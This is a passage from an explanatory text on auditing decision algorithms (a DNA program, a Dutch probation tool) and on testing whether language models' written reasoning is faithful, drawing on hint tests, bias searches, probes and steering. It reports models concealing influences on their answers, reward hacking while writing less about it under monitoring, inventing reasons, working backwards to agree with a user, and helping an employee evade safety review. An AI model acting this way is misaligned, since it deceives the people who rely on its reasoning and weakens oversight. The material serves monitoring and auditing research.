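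The date came from a sworn statement by Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory. Soon after it began using the program in early 2011, the laboratory had found a mathematical problem, taken the program offline and recoded parts of it. It did a "performance check" on the new version but did not run a second full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the tool. Lien said the laboratory did not need to tell the commission because the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

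Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, including Adams, tested that claim in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019) by running the 439 DNA mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study with the function switched on and then off. The test only imitates the original program, whose code is still not public. The function discarded data in 104 of the mixtures (24%), which is hard to reconcile with Lien's statement.

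The effect on results was smaller. The verbal label changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and people who had contributed to them. Another 28,000 comparisons matched 40 affected mixtures against 700 people who had not contributed. In five of these, the program implicated an innocent person only because of the function.

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people. Their charts, which plot the ratios for all four population groups, may support this. But the laboratory reported only the lowest ratio, and the table of labels based on it is less one-sided. Among the comparisons with innocent people, 43 labels moved towards implicating them and 73 moved away. The program wrongly implicated someone in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons whether the function was on or off, though not in the same 23. The equal totals do not help a defendant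 in one of the five cases, who could not have known that the program had discarded anything.

The laboratory's lawyer told the judge that the laboratory stood behind the science and that published criticism of the code reflected "substantial misunderstanding". Most labels stayed the same in the replay, which gives the laboratory some support but does not justify the decision to keep the change from the commission. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had meant to disadvantage the defence, and blamed a willingness to put in "sloppy fixes".

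### Version history: the Dutch probation algorithm

Programmers usually keep their code in a version-control system, which stores every change with its date and often its author and a short explanation. An auditor who can read this history doesn't have to rely on someone like Lien to learn when a change happened. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes an audit with that kind of access. The inspectorate examined the risk tools of the country's probation service between January and October 2025.

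The most important tool was OXREC, which uses 13 facts about a person to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years and sorts people into low, medium or high risk. Probation officers use it when they advise prosecutors and judges. The inspectors compared the program with the scientific publication it came from and found three errors:

- Someone had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison, so the program overstated the risk for people outside prison and understated it for prisoners.
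- The program treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been in prison. The swap happened to cancel this out, because it gave them the prisoners' formula after all.
- The weight for drug problems was 0.512 when it should have been 0.571, so the program understated drug users' risk.

The inspectors established from the version history, the code and the design documents that all three errors had been in the tool since the service started using it in 2018.

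They then simulated people with the possible combinations of answers and scored them with and without the faults in how the service used the tool. The faulty version understated the general risk of reoffending in 75% of cases, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and overstated it in most of the others. Without the faults, about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different risk category, usually a higher one. The inspectorate's press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds this up to about a quarter and says that the service used the tool around 44,000 times a year. If real cases resembled the simulated ones, the errors put roughly 9,000 assessments a year in the wrong category.

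The audit did not establish how this affected anyone's sentence, because the inspectors did not examine how far officers and judges had followed the scores. Officers could depart from a score if they gave reasons. But they had heard on an internal podcast that without OXREC their judgement was no better than tossing a coin, so a low override rate at this service would be weak evidence that the tool was accurate.

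The service began correcting the software after the inspectors told it about their first findings in July 2025. It warned that switching the tool off would seriously disrupt its work, but in February 2026 it announced a temporary stop.

### Asking for the validation study

An auditor with access to documents can also ask for the study behind each factor in a score. The first question is whether one exists. ICE never produced one for its risk score. A score without a study may still be right, but its owner has no good basis for calling it a measurement.

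A study of a tool isn't enough to show that it works for the people it now scores, because the study may have covered different people. The Dutch service used three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Researchers had validated only one of them on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995 to 2002. These tools may work well in the Netherlands today, but the service could not show that they do.

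The auditor should also check that the validation study tested the version in use. The New York laboratory validated its DNA program and then changed it. OXREC is an even clearer example. The probation service chose the tool partly because researchers had published a validation on a Dutch population. That study was good, but it tested the correct formulas, which the service never ran, so someone who asked only for the study would not have found the error.

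### How close can an audit get to intention?

Carelessness explains the New York and Dutch cases better than deliberate manipulation does, although the audits found much of what an auditor would expect from manipulation. In both cases the program departed from its published method, the departure changed results, and the people affected knew nothing about it for years. But the OXREC errors raised some people's scores and lowered others', and it is hard to think of anyone who would have wanted both.

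A consistent direction is therefore some evidence of intention, especially when the owner's stated purpose doesn't explain it, which is why the Allstate data look more suspicious than the DNA program. But the retention models may have produced the pattern without anyone at Allstate deciding to target big spenders. If the company set its software to keep as many customers as possible, and customers with high bills were less likely to leave, the software could have singled them out without being programmed to do so. Allstate would still be responsible for the prices, but the audit would not have shown that anyone chose those customers beforehand.

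A parameter that someone set to hit a target is stronger evidence. In the invented replay, the health agency's new version approves exactly 400 families. If the director had cut the budget to 400 places the month before, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. A version history showing that staff tried one threshold after another and stopped at the first one that gave 400 would be close to proof. ICE's memo about matching its scores to staff's existing decisions is a real example of this kind of evidence.

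Even then, a target isn't necessarily dishonest. An agency with 400 places has to choose somehow, and it could openly offer them to the 400 families with the highest scores. But if it tells the 401st family that an assessment found their need too low, it is laundering a budget decision. The auditor has to read the letters to families as well as the code to tell which the agency did.

A target for the total also doesn't show that the director had decided against any particular family. For a single case, such as the nurse programme's score, the best evidence would be what staff looked at after each trial run. People honestly tuning a score compare it with known results, such as how many families later needed hospital care, and stop when its errors stop shrinking. Staff who opened only the nurse programme's result each time were working towards a conclusion. A version history may not record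 which results staff opened, and many agencies build their scores in spreadsheets that keep no history.

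## How can tests from outside show whether the stated reasons drove the answer?

A spreadsheet rarely shows why its author stopped adjusting it, but a language model that writes out its reasoning seems to explain its answer. If the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reports the factors that produced the answer, a parent can find out why the model recommended closing the nurse programme by reading it. Outsiders can test whether it is faithful without seeing inside the model. They can change the input and check whether the reasoning mentions the change, or edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

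### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model keeps its answer, the hint had no influence that the model needs to disclose. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of its reasoning would say so. This is an instruction-change test in which the tester also reads the model's stated reasons.

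Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. They either suggested an answer or arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models followed these cues without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two newer "reasoning models", which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

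Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Five kinds of hint added text, and after these the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference. Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

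| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
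| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Of these hints, the professor's opinion is the closest to a principal's wish, and the two methods disagree most about it. The keyword search accepted any passage with a phrase like "professor believes", while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can therefore pass the keyword search by mentioning the professor, even if it then says it will work the problem out for itself and argues its way to the professor's answer. A reader who searches for the hint will find it there, but won't learn that it decided the result.

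The hints may not have caused some of the unacknowledged switches, because almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to first place, without adding any text, yet 186 answers switched to the target. If chance produced as many switches when the models were reminded of an earlier answer, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in that row. OpenAI has dealt with the same problem in its own tests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code that makes such estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

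Disclosure rates also depend on the experiment, so a single rate can't be treated as a fact about a model. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's version, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's standard was broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

The most useful comparison for readers of a published AI review is between the chain of thought and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The four pages the health agency published are a final answer, so a parent who also obtained the chain of thought might find the agency's wish discussed there at length.

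A model may be less likely to mention a user's wish when the wish favors the right answer. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, a director whose wish agrees with the records could get a review that never mentions the wish.

### Searching for influences nobody planted

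A hint test can detect only the influence that the tester planted. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its reasons. They call such a factor an *unverbalized bias*, and they use "bias" for any systematic influence, fair or unfair. The search needs only the model's inputs and outputs:

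1. Software sorts the cases, such as loan applications, into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each.
2. A language model reads those 30 cases, without seeing the tested model's decisions, and proposes factors that might matter, such as gender or a formal tone. It also writes instructions for adding each factor to a case, removing it, and recognising when someone cites it.
3. Another model checks sample edits and discards factors whose edits change something else as well. This removed 42% of the candidates.
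4. The tested model decides the original cases. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops that factor, since the model is already open about it.
5. For each remaining factor, the search makes two versions of every case, one with the factor and one without, and the tested model decides both.
6. The search looks at the pairs in which the decision flipped. It drops the factor if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of them.
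7. A statistical test shows whether the flips lean in one direction. The search adds more cases until the answer is clear, further testing looks hopeless, or the cases run out.

Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it, but calling the fact irrelevant does. The 30% limit is a choice, but Arcuschin and colleagues say the results are fairly robust to it because models tend to cite a factor either often or rarely.

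The test in the last step is McNemar's test, from 1947. Suppose a model decides 200 applications for nurse visits, each in two versions, and one version adds that the family rents its home. The decision is the same for 170 pairs. Of the other 30, the model approves 22 only with the added sentence and 8 only without it. If the sentence made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the test computes

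(b − c)² / (b + c) = (22 − 8)² / 30 ≈ 6.5

Chance alone produces a value this large about 1% of the time, or 1.6% by an exact coin-toss calculation. The 170 unchanged pairs don't affect the test, but they count towards the size of the effect, which is (22 − 8) / 200, or 7 percentage points.

A search that tests many factors will find some lopsided flips by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5% limit by the number of factors tested. With 50 factors, each would need a result that chance produces no more than 0.1% of the time, and the sentence about renting would not meet that limit.

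### One sentence about religion

Claude Sonnet 4, playing a loan officer, received two applications with identical finances that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in either decision. It called the applicant's debt relative to income an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt.

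Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

The reasoning did omit religion, but the 12.4% figure may exaggerate how often. The published p-value, about one in a million, implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, around 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 flipped by chance, a similar number of the 220 probably did too, which leaves about 90 that religion caused. The 12.4% corresponds to about 43 flips. Even if all 43 were among those 90, the reasoning left out religion in about half the decisions that religion changed.

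Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on seven models from 2025, with 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The table gives the effects that the models' reasoning left out.

| Task | Factor that helped the applicant | Models affected | Rise in acceptance, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Signs of being a woman | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Signs of being Black | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
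| Hiring | Speaking Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Signs of being a woman | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Minority race or ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Signs of being a woman | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority race or ethnicity | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

Every reported gender effect favoured women, and every racial effect favoured the minority group. That pattern is more certain than the individual estimates, a third of which have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The cause is less clear, because changing a name may also change what the rest of a résumé suggests, and the search can't identify which association affected the decision.

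None of this is objectivity-laundering, because nobody had decided beforehand to favour these applicants, but the researchers also ran a check that comes close to it. They wrote a bias into the system prompt of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and told the model to state the bias in its reasoning in 40 tests and to keep it secret in another 40. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%), got the direction of each right, and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the software that looks for citations mistook ordinary financial language for a mention of the hidden factor.

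An outsider can use this search to find a hidden instruction only if the instruction concerns something that varies from case to case. For example, an instruction to favour one religion shows up when the religion changes. The search would miss an instruction to recommend closure whatever the records contain, because the answer would never flip. To find that, a tester needs the instruction-change test, or an evidence-change test in which the new evidence is strong enough that the answer ought to change.

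### Omitted influences and false reasons

Reasoning can mislead by leaving out something that affected the answer, or by giving a reason that did not affect it. A tester can look for omissions by changing a factor that the reasoning doesn't mention and seeing whether the answer changes. To find a false reason, the tester changes the factor that the reasoning does mention and sees whether the answer stays the same.

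Suppose the nurse review recommends closure "because few families complete the programme". If the tester raises the completion rate from 30% to 90% and the model still recommends closure, now giving cost as the reason, the first reason was false. If the recommendation changes to "keep", completion mattered, but the agency's wish may have mattered too, by making the model require a higher rate than it otherwise would have.

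The main problem with the explanation in the loan example is that it omits religion. Debt was identical in both applications, so it can't explain why the decisions differed. But it may still have been a real reason for the rejection, since an applicant with no debt might have been approved whatever their religion. Religion seems to have changed how much debt it took for the model to reject an application.

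Grok 4.1 Fast shows how a false statement can pass a test for omissions. It discussed demographic facts far more than the other models did, and in loan cases it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search counts that as citing the factor and drops it. If the factor did affect the decision, the reasoning contained a false denial, which is arguably worse than silence. (In most of Grok's cases the effect wasn't statistically significant, so many of its denials may have been true.)

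The difference matters in court as well, since the Supreme Court objected in the census case to a contrived reason, not to unstated ones.

A false reason can be hard to recognise from the text alone. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The two passages of reasoning were 96% as similar to each other as pairs of passages that led to the same answer. Two texts about one question share much of their vocabulary anyway, so this figure understates how much the reasoning changed. Still, GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed.

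One way round this is to treat an explanation as a prediction about how the answer would change if the prompt changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent find odd behaviour in other models, guess the cause, and test the guess by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misread the code in one of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee covertly avoid safety review. The agent traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold", which a person reading the prompt would probably have thought harmless.

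This kind of investigation costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on whether each edit changed the behaviour, not on the agent's explanations, many of which are probably incomplete. This is a sensible rule for auditors too.

### Interfering with the written reasoning

Editing the prompt shows what influenced the answer, but not whether the written reasoning helped produce it. A model might settle on closure as soon as it reads the prompt and then write four pages of reasoning that don't affect its answer. To test for such post-hoc reasoning, researchers interfere with the text while the model is writing it.

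Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether the stated reasoning of Claude models drove their answers. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. According to Young's summary, the answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

For the nurse programme, a tester could stop the model at different points and demand an immediate recommendation. These are invented results for the actual records, with the number of runs out of twenty that recommend closure:

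| Reasoning written so far | Prompt includes the agency's wish to close | Prompt states no wish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| First half | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| All | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

When the prompt includes the wish, the model recommends closure almost every time before it writes any reasoning, so the reasoning contributes almost nothing. The reasoning does seem to have some effect on the recommendation when the wish is left out, because closure then becomes more common as the reasoning proceeds.

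The tester could also insert a mistake. For example, if the model has written that few families complete the programme, the tester could change "few" to "nearly all" and let the model continue. Or the tester can delete a sentence, have the model write on from that point many times, and count how often the recommendation changes. This method, called resampling, shows how much the recommendation depended on the deleted sentence.

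An answer that stays the same through all these tests is evidence of post-hoc reasoning, but not proof. The model may have corrected the inserted mistake. It may also have been able to reach the answer legitimately without writing anything, as most people can with 7 × 8. If the answer stays the same when part of the reasoning is cut, the missing text wasn't needed to reach it, but the model may still not have had the answer when the reasoning began. Probes try to check for that by reading the model's internal activity directly.

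A change in the answer shows that the written reasoning mattered, but the principal's wish may have shaped that reasoning. A model that reads "we need to justify closing" may dwell on every bad year and then base its recommendation on that one-sided list. Cutting or corrupting the reasoning would not reveal this. A tester could instead take the reasoning the model wrote with the wish in the prompt and paste it after a neutral prompt. If the model then recommends closure much more often than it does with the reasoning it wrote for the neutral prompt, the wish influenced the answer through the reasoning.

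Testers also need examples that are certainly post hoc, to check whether their test can recognise post-hoc reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a simple way to make them by giving the model the answer and requesting "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" towards it. A principal with a predetermined conclusion wants more or less the same thing.

### When training removes the evidence

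If the penalties used to train a model also apply to what it writes in its reasoning, the model can avoid them by behaving better or by writing less about what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

The behaviour was reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Over the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

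Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start and mentioned about 89 of them, then took 126 in a similar batch at the end and mentioned about 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported about 10% fewer shortcuts, when the model had actually taken 26% more.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. That supports Google's view that the pressure caused the omissions, although one pair of runs can't establish how large the effect usually is. Chen and colleagues had found a similar pattern without any such penalty. Models they trained in settings where using hints earned rewards learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

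This makes reading a model's stated reasons a weaker test. If the reasoning never mentions the principal's wish, the wish may have had no effect, or training may have taught the model not to write about such things. The text is the same in both cases. A developer who only wants reasoning to look professional might teach the model this omission by accident.

Training a model to mention hints is only a partial remedy. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints, but by only 2 points on more general questions. A model could therefore do very well on the standard hint tests and still leave out most other influences on its answers.

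Paired prompts are much less vulnerable, because they compare decisions, whatever the reasoning contains.

### Is reasoning reliable when the task can't be done without it?

Supporters of reading the reasoning make a fair point that most hints are so simple that a model can follow them without writing anything, so its failure to mention one may be weak evidence about hard tasks. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that only rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. A model may have to write out the second kind, much as a person would struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers without paper. When a model has to compute in writing, a monitor can see what it is doing.

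The forum post *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports the effect in eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones, but when using a hint required calculation, they wrote the calculation out.

The relevant property is *monitorability*, which is how well someone can identify what a model is doing, such as whether it will cause harm. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since reasoning can omit a great deal and still reveal a bad plan. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measures it by multiplying the share of bad cases a monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. The paper found that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and monitors that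 read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions.

The reply has become weaker as models have improved, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI's chief scientist, called monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. By September 2026, safety researchers were complaining that OpenAI's Astra reasoned less in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

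In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect signs of the problem. One is how much a model can do without written reasoning, which increases as the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The other is how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, which some kinds of training increase. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent.

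Further training may reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But reasoning can be informative in this sense and still hide laundering. Four pages of one-sided argument for closure are very informative about the recommendation to close, even if they never mention the agency's wish.

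The argument from necessity also helps least with the kind of influence that matters here, which is a simple hint such as "The agency needs to justify closing low-value services". A model can follow that hint without any calculation and recommend closure without writing any reasoning. The exception is an agent that has to work towards the wanted result over many steps, like those in the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues. Such an agent can leave its motive out of its reasoning, but it has to run analyses to search for the result, and a tester who gets the full log can count them.

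## Can a model's internal activity show that the answer came before the reasoning?

If a model can follow the agency's wish without writing any reasoning, it may have settled on closure by the time it finishes reading the prompt. Cutting or editing its reasoning gives only indirect evidence of this. Researchers with *white-box access*, meaning access to a model's code, weights or activations, can get more direct evidence, because they can often predict the answer from the model's internal activity before it writes anything.

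### How a probe works

A language model splits text into fragments called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list is often several thousand numbers long. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and predicts something about the model, for example which answer it will give.

The simplest kind of probe compares averages. Suppose each list had only two numbers, recorded just before the reasoning begins. They average (3, 1) when the model later recommends closure and (1, 2) when it later recommends keeping the programme. Subtracting the "keep" average from the "closure" average gives the direction (2, −1). A new case with activations (2.5, 1.2) scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1.2 = 3.8. This is higher than 2.5, the score of the point halfway between the averages, so the probe predicts closure.

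Researchers usually report a probe's AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random case of the kind it is meant to find higher than a random case of the other kind. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect probe gives 100%.

Researchers can train a probe to predict a model's answer using only the model's answers as labels. It is harder to train one to detect *motivated reasoning*, in which a hint produced the answer and the written reasoning justifies it. Researchers first have to ask each question with and without the hint, as in a hint test, to find examples in which the hint changed the answer.

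### Motivated, resistant and aligned answers

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, did this with three small models whose weights are public: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They took multiple-choice questions from four sets, covering academic subjects (MMLU), science (ARC-Challenge), algebra (AQuA) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). They used 3,200 questions from each set for training and 800 others for testing, except in science, where they used 800 and 200. For every answer option, they also wrote a version of the question with a hint pointing to that option. Nearly all the responses fell into three categories:

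| Category | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivated | A different option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | A different option | The same as without the hint |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

Anyone who knows the hint can recognise a resistant response from its final answer. But motivated and aligned responses both end with the hinted option, and both may give good reasons for it. Parents reading the nurse review would want to know whether it was motivated or aligned.

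Mirtaheri and Belkin ran each prompt only once, always taking the model's most likely next token, so some answers labelled "motivated" may have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint, as in Young's experiment. If a model's answers vary between runs, the label doesn't strictly apply to any single response. In the invented results for the nurse programme, 14 of 20 neutral runs recommended closure, compared with all 20 when the prompt included the agency's wish. The wish therefore accounts for about 6 of those 20 recommendations, but nobody could identify which ones.

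### Putting the answer in the model's mouth

The three kinds of hint were a statement that an expert favoured the option, a metadata tag marking it as the correct choice, and an earlier answer in the model's own name. In the third kind, the user asked the question, the assistant appeared to reply "The answer is (A)", and the user then asked it to explain its reasoning and give a final answer.

This prefilled answer produced the largest share of motivated responses, followed by the expert's opinion and then the metadata tag. The models resisted hints most often on algebra, presumably because they could check the hinted option by calculating, and followed them more often on common-sense questions. Judging whether a public programme is worthwhile is more like answering a common-sense question than solving an algebra problem.

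Of the three, the prefilled answer is the closest to objectivity-laundering. An official who writes "You have recommended closure, now set out the reasons" puts a model in much the same position. Software that calls a model can often write the model's earlier turns, and a reader of the published reasons would see no sign of this. The models still had to give a final answer of their own and could have given a different one, even if a request to explain an answer is partly an instruction to defend it.

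### Probes against a reader of the text

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained their probes only on the activations. For the expert and metadata hints, they left out responses whose reasoning contained words such as "hint" or "expert", so the probes had to find influences that the text did not openly mention. (They applied no such filter to the prefilled answers.)

Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 65% to 82%, depending on the model, question set and kind of hint. This is well above chance but too low to decide any individual case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are motivated. A probe with an AUC of about 80% might correctly flag 70 of them but wrongly flag 225 of the other 900, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

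The researchers also compared the probes with a text monitor, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. It received the whole prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the hint, and judged whether the answer would have been different without the hint. This comparison tested only how well each method separated motivated from aligned responses. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor, which had read the full reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. In one example, Qwen switched from A to B on a science question after seeing the metadata tag. The monitor judged that the hint had not motivated the answer, while the probe gave it a score of 0.954.

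The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on many labelled examples of the same kind of hint on the same kind of question, while the monitor had only its instructions. A larger monitor might also have done better. Still, the results show that activations contain evidence of a hint's influence that a small model misses when reading the text.

### Changing the early answer

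A probe can predict a model's answer without identifying what causes it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) also tried to test what causes the answer. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes-or-no questions, recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning, and used simple probes that compare average activations. The table shows how well the probes predicted the final answer and how much writing out the reasoning improved the models' accuracy on average.

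| Task | AUC before the reasoning, across models | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1 |
| Is an action socially acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0 |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | 10 |

The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly on tasks where reasoning hardly improved accuracy. This makes sense if the models already had an answer and the reasoning only justified it. The sports questions fit that explanation less well, because reasoning improved accuracy there almost as much as in logic. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe predicted the final sports answer with an AUC of 0.96. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 cases that the model had answered correctly,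 it changed its answer in 52% of them. The activations evidently held information that predicted the answer, but the model often needed to write out its reasoning to reach that answer.

Reasoning can still change an early answer. On anachronisms, where the probes did best, replacing the model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake changed the answer in 52% to 78% of cases.

To test causation, Cox and colleagues *steered* the models. Let *h* be the activations at one layer and *w* the direction from "no" to "yes" that the probe found. During the reasoning and the answer, they replaced *h* with

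h′ = h + αw

where a positive *α* pushes towards "yes", a negative one pushes towards "no", and its size sets the strength of the push. Pushing away from the original answer often reversed it. Pushes of the same size in random directions also changed some answers, since a confused model guesses, but the probe's direction was more effective for every model and task.

Some models then invented a fact that supported the new answer. One justified its new verdict on a sports sentence by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises but drew the wrong conclusion. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

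In a sample of 200 steered responses, a second model classified 47 as inventing facts to support the answer, 40 as drawing a conclusion that didn't follow from true premises, and 108 as having both faults. Incoherence became more common as the steering got stronger. Cox and colleagues also kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have changed some answers directly, without altering any earlier decision.

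### Does this happen in reasoning models?

Those five models had no special training in long reasoning. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, the early answer was much harder to predict on every task except anachronisms. Steering hardly worked, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out much of the answer in the text itself.

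In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) got stronger results from two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied a model's decision to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Their probes predicted this decision before any reasoning, with an AUC above 90% for both models on both sets of test questions. The strongest pushes reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of the push, while pushes along an unrelated direction reversed none.

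Again, the reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When asked to "play baby Shark", Qwen normally wrote that its only tool set the volume and could not play music. With a push towards using tools, it described the same problem, then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100. In 58 cases, two AI judges agreed on how such a push had changed Qwen's decision. Of these, 53 involved invented facts, default values or user intentions.

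The written reasoning still played a part, however. On the same questions, the strongest push towards using a tool changed 62% of Qwen's decisions when it reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. The push may have worked partly by changing the reasoning, although it also had more tokens to act on when Qwen reasoned first.

The conflict with GPT-OSS 20B may be partly technical. Esakkiraja and colleagues could also predict that model's tool decisions early, but they left it out of their steering experiments because its architecture requires a different steering technique. The weak steering result is therefore poor evidence that the model's reasoning is more honest.

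### Working backwards from the user's answer

A wish for a particular answer can also shape the reasoning one step at a time, without the model having the whole argument ready at the start. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used circuit tracing, which breaks the model's activations into *features* (patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts) and traces how some features strengthen others as the model produces each word.

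A user asked Claude to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine without a calculator, but it gave a value of about 0.8, which becomes 4 when multiplied by 5. (The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.76.) The written calculation starts with the cosine and ends with the answer, but a trace of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards to 0.8 from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5.

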